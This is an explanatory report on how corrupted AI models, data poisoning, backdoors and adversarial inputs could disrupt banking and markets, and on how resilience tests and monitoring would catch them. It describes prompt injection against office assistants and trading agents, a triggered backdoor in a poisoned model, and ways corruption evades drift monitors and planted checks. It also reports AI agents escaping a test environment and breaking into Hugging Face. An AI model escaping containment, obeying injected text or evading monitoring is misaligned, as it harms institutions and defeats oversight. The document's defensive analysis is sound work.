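A model that approves too many loans could do more harm, because nobody complains about an approved loan. The FPC's scenario, in which many lenders share the same flaw and cut lending together once the losses appear, would take years to develop, so supervisors would have time to notice, provided they compare lenders. Lenders' capital would absorb some of the losses, and people still review most large loans to companies.

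### Simulated traders that agree

Sarah Breeden warned in June 2026 that AI agents could cause a "market meltdown" if they all responded to one signal in the same way, according to The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026). Researchers have tested this idea only in simulations.

Wang and Saxena measured how three language models traded, then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that made the same decisions. With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the market in every run, because each agent sold its whole holding in a single order and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. In another test, without an attacker, 400 agents whose model sold when prices fell deepened a simulated crash the size of the 2010 flash crash from 9.2% to 17.3%.

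The Limit Up-Limit Down pause did not start in any of 300 runs with a fake headline, possibly because prices stopped falling before the 15 seconds were up. Two other controls removed both effects. One froze the agents' orders without waiting for the language model to respond, and the other was a firm loss limit enforced outside the model. None of the 15 academic trading designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the model. But loss limits that work by selling may help less in a real market, because many firms could hit their limits together.

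Real agents would also be less synchronised. They would hold different shares and read the headline at different times, and some would take minutes to decide. This would give other buyers a chance to step in.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models the same 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each trade that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value. The rest of each trade, such as reactions to trends or analysts' opinions, was correlated across models, and more strongly among more capable ones. Using models from different providers did not significantly reduce the correlation.

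Adding more traders cancels out their independent errors but not the errors they share, as with the banks that shared a flawed estimate of default rates. Ross and colleagues estimated that one trader's leftover actions have a variance of 0.021, of which 0.010 is shared, so even an unlimited number of these traders would diversify the risk no better than about two independent ones. The link with capability is less certain than the variance estimate because it rests on 21 pairs drawn from only seven models.

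Agreement among traders can make prices more accurate when the traders are right. In the study's simulated market, prices tracked the asset's true value more closely as language models replaced traders who acted at random. But in markets made up entirely of language models, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline when every agent read eight comments claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. The test favoured the attacker because the comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, which makes them partly a prompt injection, and because the market had no traders who knew the true value and could profit from the error.

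Evidence on whether AI traders herd is mixed. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, experiments at the US Federal Reserve found that language-model agents copied other traders less than people do, while a separate study found that models copied analysts' ratings when they could see them. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that language-model agents kept prices near their true value but used less varied strategies than people did. These results are compatible with Ross's. Agents may ignore one another's trades and still make the same mistake because they read the same text and reason in similar ways.

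### One firm's model or everyone's

Suppose 20 banks of equal size each have a 2% chance a year of a model failure that stops their payments for a day. If the failures are independent, the chance that half the banks stop payments on the same day is practically zero. Now suppose ten of them switch to one supplier, whose model has a 0.5% chance a year of such a failure. Each of the ten is now a quarter as likely to have a failure, so a bank that looks only at its own risk would be right to switch. But there is now a 1 in 200 chance each year that all ten banks, half the market, stop payments together.

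Banks that use the same model supplier won't necessarily share every failure, because they set their own thresholds, often train on their own customers' data and may install updates on different days. If one bank installs an update a week early, an obvious fault will warn the others, but a backdoor or a slow rise in missed fraud probably won't show up that quickly.

Trading models are less concentrated than other AI. The Bank of England found that trading firms and hedge funds tended to develop theirs in-house. *FIFAI II*, a report from Canada's banking regulator, OSFI, describes an October 2025 workshop whose participants thought that Canadian firms' own trading models should help reduce herding. They were more worried about the small number of companies that supply language models and cloud computing. When asked what would best protect firms against such third-party risks, 52% chose new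 laws for AI suppliers.

The UK has begun to use its powers over some of these suppliers. The Treasury designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties, and oversight began on 13 July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). On 17 November, the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). The EU had already designated 19 technology companies in November 2025, and UK and EU regulators agreed in January to cooperate on oversight, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU on Critical Third-Party Tech* (2026).

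The UK designations meet the deadline that MPs set for cloud providers, but only partly meet it for AI. None of the nine mainly develops AI models, although the big cloud companies also sell access to them. The regulators oversee only the services that the Treasury considers systemic, which may not include every model those companies offer. BlackRock's designation may be the most relevant to corrupted models. The company has supplied other institutions with its Aladdin investment management technology for over 20 years, so an error there could mislead many investors about the same risk.

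### The absence of a known case

As of early December 2026, no attack on a model appears to have disrupted a critical market function. In the Two Sigma case, altered models allegedly cost clients $165 million, but markets kept functioning normally. The Binance theft was far larger. Hackers used an AI tool as one step in stealing cryptocurrency, but there is no public evidence that they corrupted a model.

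The possibility of undetected attacks is a weak answer to this objection. An attacker could alter a fraud screen unnoticed for months, but people would notice if payments or clearing stopped, even if finding the cause took time. The record is therefore better evidence that attacks on models haven't caused major disruption than that they haven't occurred.

Five years without such a disruption is weaker evidence about the future. If disruptions happened at random at a constant rate *r* per year, the chance of seeing none in five years would be e^(−5*r*), which falls below 5% only if *r* is more than about 0.6. At that threshold, the five-year record rules out disruptions more often than about once every 20 months, but not one every five years. The rate is also unlikely to stay constant if firms give models more freedom to act and rely on the same few suppliers.

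The objection does justify prioritising ordinary limits and backup arrangements over defences against elaborate attacks. Those controls would also have reduced the damage from the incidents at Knight and Citigroup, which did not involve attacks.

### Measuring shared dependence

Supervisors could largely answer this question for payments, clearing and credit by asking the largest firms which models and data feeds can trigger an action without human approval. For each one, the firm would report the supplier, the value of business that depends on it daily and the most damage it could do before a separate limit stopped it. Supervisors would add up the answers by supplier. If no single model or feed could disrupt more than, say, 2% of the country's payments, they could reasonably leave the problem to individual firms. If one could disrupt a third, they would need a plan for the whole system,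 however reliable that supplier had been.

*Agentic Trading* (2026), a review of research on trading agents, reports a lack of studies of their combined effect on markets at scale. In June 2026 central banks launched BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) to observe language-model portfolio managers, but it uses a simulated market. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that had recorded coordination across firms in a live market, although a suitable measure has existed for decades. It takes the gap between the share of traders buying a particular stock and the average share across all stocks, then subtracts the gap expected by chance. If 50% of agents are normally buyers but only 10% are buying one stock after a headline, the measure is 0.4 minus the gap expected by chance.

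Brokers could calculate this if they marked orders that came from AI agents, and regulators could combine the figures across brokers. The simulated crashes would be much more credible if scores were high after news that later proved false and agents made up a large share of total trading. If agents usually split between buying and selling, or traded too little to move prices, the main danger would still be the ordinary automation that caused trouble in 2010 and 2012.

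## What do today's resilience tests examine?

Most of today's resilience tests examine whether a financial firm can keep working, or recover, after an outage or a break-in. Banks also check their models, but mainly for unintentional errors. Few public exercises have included an attack on an AI system, and in the most detailed published example, the poisoned model belonged to an airport. Regulators are now planning AI tests, but these mostly concern attackers who use AI to break into ordinary software.

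### Four kinds of test

| Test | What the testers examine or attack | What they measure | Whether it covers a corrupted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model validation | One model and its data | Accuracy, sound design and stability | Yes, but mainly for accidental errors |
| Firm's scenario test | An important business service, often in a discussion | Time to restore the service, compared with its impact tolerance | Only if the firm writes such a scenario |
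| Threat-led penetration test | Live systems and the staff who run them | How far the testers get, and whether anyone notices | Only if the testers choose the model or its data as a target |
| Sector-wide stress test or exercise | Many firms, or a service they share | Coordination, recovery and the spread of harm | Only if the organisers choose such a scenario |

A bank's model validators and penetration testers are usually different people, so both can miss an intruder who tampers with a model. The validators understand the model but don't normally look for intruders, while the penetration testers look for ways into the bank's systems but may never check whether the model's answers have changed.

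### Model validation

In validation, specialists who did not build a model check whether it is fit for its purpose. The UK's main guidance is the Bank of England's *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23), which took effect in May 2024. Under this guidance, a bank should list its models, rank them by importance and have each one independently validated. It should also have a plan for restricting or replacing a model that performs badly. The guidance applies only to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements, so it leaves out many smaller lenders and trading firms.

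US regulators took a similar approach in their 2011 guidance. Validators were to examine whether a model's design made sense, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what happened. The regulators revised the guidance in April 2026 and excluded generative AI and AI agents from its scope. Banks may still validate those systems, but they have less direction on how.

These checks should catch many accidents, such as amounts recorded in pence instead of pounds. They could also expose the credit bureau feed that replaced blanks with zeros, if the validator counted how often each value appears.

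Deliberate corruption is harder for validators to catch, especially if their test payments contain the same false labels as the training data. Validation also covers only one version of the model at one time, so it would miss a change an engineer made to the approved file the next day.

According to Breeden, the Bank's discussions with chief risk officers in October 2025 also covered explainability, data and overfitting (when a model learns accidental details of its training data), and the ranking of models by importance. She does not list deliberate tampering. It could have come up under data or monitoring, but a bank could follow all of that advice and still assume that nobody had falsified its records.

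Other US authorities have started to write AI-specific guidance. Watson (2026), in *AI Is Becoming a Bank Risk-Control Problem, Not Just a Tech Experiment*, reports that the US Treasury published a risk management framework for AI in financial services in February. It adapts NIST's general AI framework to financial firms and covers resilience and accountability throughout a system's life. NIST has also sought comments on a draft framework for testing and validating AI systems. This could help validators look for attacks as well as mistakes if banks put it into practice.

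### Firms' own scenarios

Since March 2025, UK rules have required firms to be able to keep their important business services within their impact tolerances during severe but plausible disruption. Firms choose their own scenarios to test this. The FCA's guidance on those scenarios includes the corruption, deletion or manipulation of data critical to a service.

A firm could therefore include poisoned training data in its tests without waiting for a new rule. But these tests usually measure recovery time, which suits an outage better than an integrity failure with no obvious start.

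Firms get some of their ideas from the Dynamic Scenario Library, produced by the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), in which UK authorities and financial firms work together. UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, describes the library as the industry's guide to the severe but plausible scenarios that firms are testing. The October 2025 version includes the two AI scenarios that Breeden mentioned to the MPs. As she described them, both involve attackers who use AI, though a firm could extend either by having the intruder alter a model after breaking in.

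Many banks have hardly tested AI scenarios. According to the consultancy KPMG (2026), more than nine in ten banking executives believed that their bank could withstand a large-scale AI disruption, but around half had run only one scenario test and more than a quarter had run none. KPMG sells advice on this kind of problem, so it has a commercial reason to stress how unprepared banks are. "AI disruption" is also a broad term, and executives may have been thinking of a supplier's outage or an attack by criminals using AI, so probably fewer banks have tested what would happen if their own models were corrupted.

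### Hired attackers on live systems

In a threat-led penetration test, a firm hires people to attack it. Specialists first study which real attackers are likely to target the firm and what methods they would use. A second team then uses those methods against the firm's live systems. Only a small group at the firm knows about the test, so the organisers can see whether security staff notice the attack and how they respond.

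The UK version is CBEST, which the Bank of England introduced in 2014. The Bank lists three other tools for assessing cyber resilience. STAR-FS is similar to CBEST, but firms manage it with less involvement from regulators. CQUEST is a questionnaire, and CORST is the sector-wide stress test.

The European Central Bank (ECB) and the EU's national central banks published a common testing method, TIBER-EU, in 2018. The EU made such tests compulsory for its most important financial firms through the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Those firms must normally run a test at least every three years. It must cover some or all of their critical or important functions, and the attack itself must last at least 12 weeks. If a supplier runs the tested systems, the firm must involve the supplier.

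None of these schemes excludes AI. Testers could aim to reach the file that holds a fraud model's weights, or the database of case labels. They could also send a hidden instruction to an AI agent that reads invoices. But testers would rarely want to corrupt a live fraud model, because real thieves might benefit before the bank could restore it. They would more likely prove that they could have changed the file and stop there. The bank would learn that its access controls had failed, but not whether its staff would have noticed wrong scores from a corrupted model.

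The 12-week minimum is long enough for some poisoning attacks but too short for slower methods. In Paladini's simulation, the thieves needed two months against detectors that the bank retrained every one or two weeks. The alleged changes to Two Sigma's models, however, went on for 21 months. A bank that waits three months before training on new payments would also not train on the testers' payments until after a 12-week attack had ended.

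Models also change between tests. A bank that retrains its fraud screen every month will deploy about 36 versions in three years, and a penetration test will examine one or a few of them. The gap in coverage matters less for access controls, which usually change more slowly.

Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026) summarises a discussion in which some EU officials thought that the new rules had improved supervision. One considered DORA a solid framework for supervisors to build on. Another said that cyber stress tests had helped bank managers understand the risks better, although boards still needed more expertise. That shortage would matter even more if a model were corrupted, since directors would have to decide whether to stop using a system that appeared to be working normally.

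### When payment data can't be trusted

The closest thing to an official UK test of an integrity failure took place in 2022 and did not involve AI. The Bank of England asked the providers and users of a UK retail payment scheme to model the effects of a disruption to data integrity, according to its *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*.

Suppose a bank has a million payments to make today, and a fault has changed the account number on 1% of them, but nobody knows which ones. The bank can send them all on time, with 10,000 going to the wrong accounts, or hold them all for a two-day check, which makes all of them late. The bank doesn't have this choice in an outage, because it can't send anything until it restores the system.

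The Bank drew two main lessons from the test. The first was that firms should plan to reduce the harm from a delay as well as look for another way to make the payments. They could give customers credit, for example, so that someone whose wages are stuck could use an overdraft to buy food while their bank checks its records. The second was that the industry needed experts who could respond to such an event and processes for coordinating them.

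The FPC changed its impact tolerance as a result. It had expected the financial system to complete critical payments by the end of the day they were due. In March 2023 it accepted that in some cases, such as when data might be corrupt, meeting that deadline could do more harm than missing it. This is a useful precedent for AI, because a bank that doubts its fraud screen may also have to choose between acting quickly and checking the screen's decisions first.

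The 2022 test is less informative about whether anyone would notice a corrupted model, because participants knew from the Bank's scenario that the data were wrong. They also had a better way to repair the damage than a firm with a corrupted model would have. A bank can compare an altered account number with the customer's original instruction, but it has no original record of what a payment's fraud score should have been.

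The Bank's next test, in 2024, covered wholesale services, which financial firms provide to one another. Participants supplied data and attended workshops on how they would respond to hypothetical disruptions. The Bank looked at how harm might spread through financial losses, interrupted operations and lost confidence. It concluded that firms needed to better understand their role in keeping the system stable.

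One difficulty was deciding when to disconnect from a firm in trouble. Cutting every link may stop an attack from spreading, but it also stops the firm's payments and trades. The Bank of England wanted firms to understand these choices well enough to keep the connections that were safe. It accepted that such decisions would always depend on judgement and that firms could not rehearse every one. It suggested that they consider in advance how they would approach a range of scenarios.

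In 2024, the ECB ran a cyber stress test that asked 109 banks to imagine an attack had got past all their defences and severely affected the databases behind their core systems. All the banks described how they would respond, and 28 also had to carry out a recovery test. Banks often recover from this kind of attack by restoring clean backups, which would also help if an intruder had altered a model the night before. But if the bank had trained the model on poisoned data six months earlier, the recent backups would contain the same poisoned model.

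### Exercises in which the AI was the victim

The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partnership with industry, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), have held two tabletop exercises about attacks on AI systems. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an imaginary incident and nobody attacks a real system.

The first exercise took place in June 2024. Participants included OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and the FBI, according to Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024). The law firm Alston & Bird reports that there were over 50 participants from government agencies and companies, and that the scenario included phishing messages written with the help of AI. The attackers in the scenario also tricked an employee into downloading a malicious generative AI model.

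The second exercise, in September 2024, was set in financial services, and participants tested a draft playbook for handling AI security incidents. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the aims of both exercises included improving information sharing and plans for responding to multi-stage incidents. CISA says about 150 specialists took part across the two.

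CISA's page gives the scenario for the first exercise only, so it doesn't show how the imaginary financial system failed in the second or whether participants had to discover the problem themselves. The stated aims suggest that the organisers mainly wanted to see how companies and agencies would work together. Testing that is valuable because a bank that rents a language model would need its supplier's help to investigate, but the exercise is weak evidence that any bank could detect a corrupted model.

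The French exercise is easier to assess because ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, published the scenario. *AI & Cyber* (2025) describes the crisis exercise, held on 11 February 2025 during the AI Action Summit. In the scenario, a fictional company supplied AI systems to several customers, and two groups of attackers exploited it in different ways.

The financial victim was a fictional company, Novatrade Capital. It used the supplier's open-source office assistant to summarise emails and search for documents. Researchers had publicly disclosed a weakness in the assistant, and opportunistic attackers exploited this weakness through prompt injection to steal confidential information. The attackers could use the assistant to reach data about critical activities that Novatrade managed on its ordinary computer systems.

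The more elaborate attack was on an airport. State-backed attackers had secretly entered the supplier's systems before the exercise began and planted a backdoor in a video surveillance model by poisoning its training data. Once the airport was using the model, the attackers activated the backdoor by showing the cameras a special symbol. The model began to behave erratically and raised a false alarm that gradually led to the airport's evacuation.

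A bank could learn from both stories. The airport's case resembles that of a lender whose supplier delivers a credit model with a backdoor, as in the loan example from Goldwasser and colleagues. But the airport's failure was very visible, unlike a backdoor that makes a fraud screen approve a few of the attacker's payments. Novatrade's assistant leaked information, which can be very costly, but nobody in that part of the story made it send money or approve a bad loan.

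### Exercises about attackers who use AI

Financial firms have also rehearsed attacks in which criminals use AI but the firms' own models work normally. FS-ISAC (2024) advertised a half-day exercise for October 2024 in which an attacker would use deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio) and trading algorithms to damage public confidence in financial firms. The organisers thought this could cause runs on firms and let the attacker profit from falling share prices. UK Finance describes another FS-ISAC exercise, in which security staff from Europe, the Middle East and Africa defended their institutions against a deepfake attack.

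The false information in these exercises mainly targets people's beliefs. A trading model might also process a deepfake video and sell in response, which would make the video an adversarial input. An exercise would test that only if the organisers asked what each firm's models would do with the false information.

Attention shifted to hacking in 2026. In a joint statement in May, the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury warned that current models could already do more than a skilled human practitioner, faster and at lower cost. In June, CMORG warned in its guidance that firms might have to fix weaknesses in days instead of weeks (A&O Shearman, *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience*, 2026). Andrew Bailey's letter to the G20 also asked firms and technology suppliers to prepare for disruption at several firms at once (Martin, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*,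 2026).

### What regulators plan to test next

The Bank of England will include a scenario about frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, in its 2027 stress test of cyber and operational resilience. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank confirmed this in its November *Financial Stability Report*. The test will examine how firms and the wider sector respond to AI-related disruption and restore their services.

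That description is broad enough to include a corrupted model, but the Bank of England's earlier statements point to attackers who use AI. In July, the Bank wrote that its AI testing would probably need to focus more on disruption that hits many firms at once or spreads through technology suppliers. It also wanted to know whether existing arrangements would be adequate if frontier AI left firms less time to contain an attack and recover. The three possible futures it described differed mainly in how well firms and their suppliers kept up with newly discovered software weaknesses, and none centred on a model that gives wrong answers.

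The focus reflects what firms expect. According to Business Quarter, 88% of firms in the regulators' survey thought frontier AI's cyber capabilities would have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years. The Bank is also updating CBEST to reflect what attackers can now do. Hired attackers with better tools will probably find more ways into a bank, including ways to reach its models. Whether they then test the models will still depend on the goals the organisers set.

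In October 2026 CMORG ran an industry-wide simulation of disruption at a global cloud provider. The Bank of England launched a stress test on the same theme that April and will publish the findings in summer 2027. A cloud outage could stop a bank's models, but that would be an availability failure rather than one caused by corrupted data, manipulated models or adversarial inputs. UK authorities planned a further exercise for December on how they would coordinate during simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI.

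The 2027 test also has limits on who takes part. The Bank invites all systemically important firms to participate in rotation, but they can decline. It plans to bring in organisations it doesn't regulate as observers and advisers. An AI company could contribute expertise in that role, but it would not have to show that it could find a fault in its own model.

Another Bank exercise, the system-wide exploratory scenario, tests how the actions of banks, insurers and investors affect one another. AI turmoil is among the options for the next round, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), but the Bank has not decided. The current round, on private markets, already includes a fall in the value of AI companies as part of a wider recession. A round about trading agents that all sell together would be closer to what the Treasury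 Committee asked for in January, but it could still leave out tampering.

The G7 countries are making similar plans. In May 2026 their finance ministries, central banks and supervisors rehearsed a large cyber-attack on all seven countries, according to the G7 Cyber Expert Group's *G7 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026). The published summary doesn't mention AI. In October, G7 finance ministers were planning simulated AI attacks on their largest banks, according to *Страны G7 проведут ИИ-стресс-тесты для банков* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant that cites the Financial Times. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, confirmed that the ministers had agreed to hold exercises on advanced AI. The simulated attacks would also use AI against the banks' ordinary systems.

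One kind of attack could lead to the other. Kommersant also reports that hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face, in an incident that became public in July 2026. An attacker with such access might be able to alter a model that banks later download. A scenario could therefore begin with an AI-driven break-in and end with a corrupted credit model. Participants would learn about the corrupted model only if the organisers continued the exercise after the website was back in service.

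### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require

Unlike most of these rules, the EU's AI Act names specific attacks. Article 15 requires providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to make them suitably accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, security measures must prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err. The article describes model poisoning as tampering with pre-trained components used in training, which is only one form of model manipulation.

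Article 15 also covers accidents. Providers must make high-risk systems as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which can include having backup plans. If a system keeps learning after its release, the provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs will affect its future inputs. A credit model that learns from its own lending decisions could fall under this rule.

Many important financial models fall outside the article, however. The high-risk category includes systems that judge people's creditworthiness or that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. The law explicitly exempts AI that detects financial fraud from the creditworthiness category, and the high-risk category also leaves out trading models and systems for lending to companies. In the earlier examples, the lender that refuses an applicant at a 40% default probability would have to comply,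 but the bank whose fraud screen lets a thief's £437.19 through would not.

The rules for these high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Systems in use before that date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, so some older credit models may stay outside the rules for years.

The article doesn't prescribe a test or set the number of poisoned records a model must withstand. Providers have to assess their systems and document the results, and technical standards should eventually give them more detail. To prepare, a lender could first test its model against the attacks in the published credit-scoring experiments, but passing those tests would not prove that the model could resist a backdoor inserted by a supplier.

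## How would each failure appear in a resilience test?

A corrupted fraud model might hold thousands of genuine payments, which staff would notice within an hour or two. Or it might let a few chosen thefts through each day without raising an alarm. Existing resilience tests suit the first case fairly well, because the bank must recover from an obvious problem. They reveal much less about the second, because most start with participants being told that something has gone wrong.

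### Signs, wrong guesses and causes

The detection times in this table are rough estimates for a bank that screens payments.

| Failure | First visible sign | Likely misdiagnosis | Evidence that identifies the cause | Time to detection | Route to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data corruption | A jump in held payments after retraining, or a slow rise in reported fraud | A wave of fraud, or a change in customers' habits | Only versions trained on certain records make the error | Hours if genuine payments stop, weeks or months if thefts pass | Return to an earlier version, remove the bad records and retrain |
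| Model manipulation | Scores or losses change although nobody has retrained the model | A software fault or a routine update | The live file or settings differ from the approved copy | Minutes with a working file check, possibly over a year without one | Reload the approved copy and cut off the intruder's access, or replace the supplier's model |
| Adversarial input | A cluster of losses with similar inputs, while overall scores look normal | Ordinary fraud or bad luck | The approved model makes the same error, and a small change to the input corrects it | Minutes for a bad trade, weeks for a stolen payment | Block the pattern and verify the facts that the attacker faked |

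Participants can often tell the three failures apart by scoring the same suspicious payments with the live model, a stored copy of the approved model and an older version. If the live model and the approved copy disagree, the model has changed since approval. If those two agree but the older version gives the right answers, retraining probably caused the error. If all three versions make the same mistake, the most likely cause is an adversarial input or a new kind of fraud.

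Comparing versions of the model can mislead, because a backdoor that a supplier built in before delivery will be in every version, and so will any corruption older than the bank's oldest copy. Either would look like an adversarial input, and rolling back the model would not remove it.

### Limits on wrong decisions

An integrity failure has no obvious start, so a bank could stay within a tolerance measured in hours while its model made thousands of mistakes.

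UK rules allow a better measure. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, sets these rules out in its guidance for firms, *Impact tolerances*. Every tolerance must include a length of time, but firms must also consider adding a limit on the volume or value of interrupted transactions. Such a limit would help with wrongly held payments but not with thefts, because a stolen payment that arrives on time has not been interrupted.

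A bank could limit the harm itself. If a fault causes *r* wrong decisions a day, each costing *v* on average, and the bank takes *T* days to notice and stop it, the total harm is

*H* = *r* × *v* × *T*.

If the bank will accept at most £1 million of extra theft from one fault, and the fault lets through 40 thefts a day of £2,500 each, the bank has ten days to find and stop the fault. At 400 thefts a day, it has one day. The tolerance still includes a time limit, as the rules require, but the limit is shorter when harm builds up faster. Late payments need a separate limit, perhaps on the number that take more than four hours.

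The right figure depends on whom the tolerance protects. The PRA wants firms to set it at the point where further disruption would threaten their own safety or, for the most important firms, UK financial stability. A large bank could lose far more than £1 million before reaching that point. A limit based on harm to customers would be much stricter.

Counting wrong decisions as they happen is also difficult. If 40 thefts are hidden among 2 million payments, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 2% chance of including at least one. The bank would do better to sample where theft is likely. If all 40 were among 20,000 large payments to new accounts, a random sample of 1,000 of those payments would include two thefts on average.

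### Sixty thousand false holds

A flood of false holds is easier to rehearse. In a simplified example, payments arrive and bank staff work at a steady rate around the clock. The bank screens 2,000,000 payments a day and wrongly holds 0.1% of them, or 2,000. Its staff can clear 5,000 held payments a day. The model also blocks 1,600 thefts a day outright, averaging £2,500 each, and misses another 400. At midnight the bank deploys a version retrained on corrupt data, and false holds rise to 3%, or 60,000 a day.

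| Time | Wrongly held so far | Still waiting | What participants face |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01:00 | 2,500 | 2,300 | Holds are thirty times their usual rate. Is this a wave of fraud or a faulty model? |
| 04:00 | 10,000 | 9,200 | Almost every held payment that staff check is genuine. Should they stop the model? |
| 08:00 | 20,000 | 18,300 | Customers are calling about missing wages. Whom should the bank tell, and which payments should it release first? |
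| 12:00 | 30,000 | 27,500 | Can the fallback carry the load? Is any older version safe to use? |
| 24:00 | 60,000 | 55,000 | If nobody has stopped the model, another 55,000 payments will be waiting by the next midnight. |

If the bank stopped the model at 04:00, it would need something in its place. With no screening, the 1,600 thefts the bank normally blocks would go through, costing about £4 million a day. Suppose the fallback is a set of simple rules that wrongly holds 0.4% of payments, or 8,000 a day. Staff still can't keep up, so the backlog grows by 3,000 a day. If the bank switches to these rules at noon, it ends the day with 29,000 payments waiting instead of 55,000.

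*Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test* (Breeden and Mackinnon, 2023) advised firms to consider the capacity of their fallback systems, identify their most critical payments in advance and prepare messages to the public. These steps would also help when an AI system fails. A test should make participants run the fallback at full volume, because a procedure that works for 500 payments may fail with 2 million.

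The fallback also has to be independent of the fault. CPMI-IOSCO's *Cyber resilience toolkit* (2026), voluntary guidance from international bodies of central banks and market regulators, describes backup facilities that do the same essential work with different technology. Handwritten rules meet that standard fairly well, but a second machine learning model may not if it was trained on the same corrupt records.

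An older version of the model could clear the backlog much faster than staff. Once the bank has restored normal screening, staff can review only 3,000 extra payments a day, so the 27,500 waiting at noon would take them over nine days. An uncorrupted older version could rescore all of the morning's payments and would wrongly hold only about 1,000. But if the older version is corrupt too, it may release fraudulent payments along with the wages.

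Firms may disagree about when to suspend a service. In an earlier UK exercise, some participants were more willing than others to do so when the integrity of a system was in doubt, according to Data Protection Report (2019). The PRA and the FPC both accept that continuing a service can sometimes do more harm than suspending it.

Other firms may act before the affected bank has decided what to tell them. In August 2025, a technical problem at PayPal apparently disabled its fraud filters, according to heise online's *Paypal*. German banks noticed millions of suspicious direct debits and stopped more than €10 billion in PayPal payments, according to a newspaper report cited in Business Recorder's *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns*. Nobody has shown that an AI model was at fault, but the case suggests that a realistic exercise should let other banks cut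 off the affected bank while its managers are still discussing whether to warn them.

The bank also has to decide whom to tell internally. Engineers need the details to find the fault, but if an insider caused it, a message to the whole team would give that person time to delete the evidence.

### Forty thefts a day

In the quiet version, the corrupted model at the same bank still wrongly holds the usual 2,000 payments, but it lets through one chosen kind of theft. The number of thefts it blocks falls from 1,600 a day to 1,560.

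The bank retrains its model every two weeks, and someone adds the bad records just after one retraining, so the first corrupted version goes live in week 2. Thieves then begin taking £100,000 a day. Victims need about three weeks to notice and report their losses, so reported theft starts to rise in week 5, from 400 cases a day to 440. The fraud team blames a new scam. In week 12, an investigator notices that many of the victims' payments share an unusual combination of amount, hour and account age. By then, thieves have taken £7 million in 2,800 payments.

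No service stopped during those weeks, so a tolerance measured in hours was never breached. The thefts would have reached a £1 million limit after ten days, about two months before the investigator found the pattern. This delay is also a problem for the test's organisers, because most exercises last a few hours and participants would have nothing to discuss if they were given only what staff would see in the first few weeks.

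A real screening failure lasted much longer, from July 2017 to January 2023. During that time, Starling Bank checked its customers against only 39 of the 3,088 people on the UK sanctions list (FCA, 2024). The cause was a wrong setting, not an attack, and the FCA does not describe the system as AI. For the last seven months, the screen produced no sanctions alerts for individual customers. Starling didn't track the number of alerts and had no formal method for testing the screen. Running one randomly chosen name from the list through the system as a test customer would have had about a 99% chance of exposing the fault.

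### What monitoring would catch

Banks often monitor models with drift statistics, which measure how far the current data or scores have moved from a reference period. A common one is the population stability index. The bank sorts scores into bands and calculates

PSI = Σ (*aᵢ* − *eᵢ*) ln(*aᵢ*/*eᵢ*),

where *eᵢ* is the share of payments that fell in band *i* during the reference period and *aᵢ* is the share now. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large shift.

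That rule would miss even the flood. With two bands, "held" and "not held", the wrongly held share rises from 0.1% to 3%, and

PSI = 0.029 × ln(0.03/0.001) − 0.029 × ln(0.97/0.999) ≈ 0.099.

Banks often use ten equal-sized bands instead, which would hide the change further. If the extra held payments moved into the top band in equal numbers from the other nine, the index would be only 0.008. A count of holds would show the thirtyfold rise at once. In the quiet version, the index for blocked payments would be less than one millionth, so no sensible alarm setting could detect the change.

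*Planted test cases* are payments with known answers that the bank regularly scores with the live model. The bank could use 100 past thefts that the previous version caught. The blind spot in the example covers 2.5% of such thefts, so the chance that it includes at least one of the 100 is 1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 92%. Staff have to check each answer separately, because one extra miss would hardly change the average. Legitimate retraining can also cause misses, which staff would need to investigate too. Planted cases cannot reveal a backdoor unless at least one contains the trigger, and an insider who knows the cases can make the corrupted model pass them.

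Comparing the main model with a second one can reveal patterns that nobody thought to plant. Suppose the second model would normally block 500 payments a day that the main model allows, and the corruption raises that to 540. If the number varied only by chance, the rise would stand out after about three days. If it typically moved up or down by 100 a day for other reasons, the bank would need about eight weeks to detect the rise. The second model must have learned from different records, or it may miss the same payments.

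Delayed fraud labels are the most direct evidence, but they leave out unreported thefts. A rise in reported thefts is also easy to misread, because fraud also rises when criminals invent a new scam. The bank could instead group confirmed thefts by pattern and check whether an older version of the model would have caught each group. In the example, that might have exposed the problem in week 6 rather than week 12.

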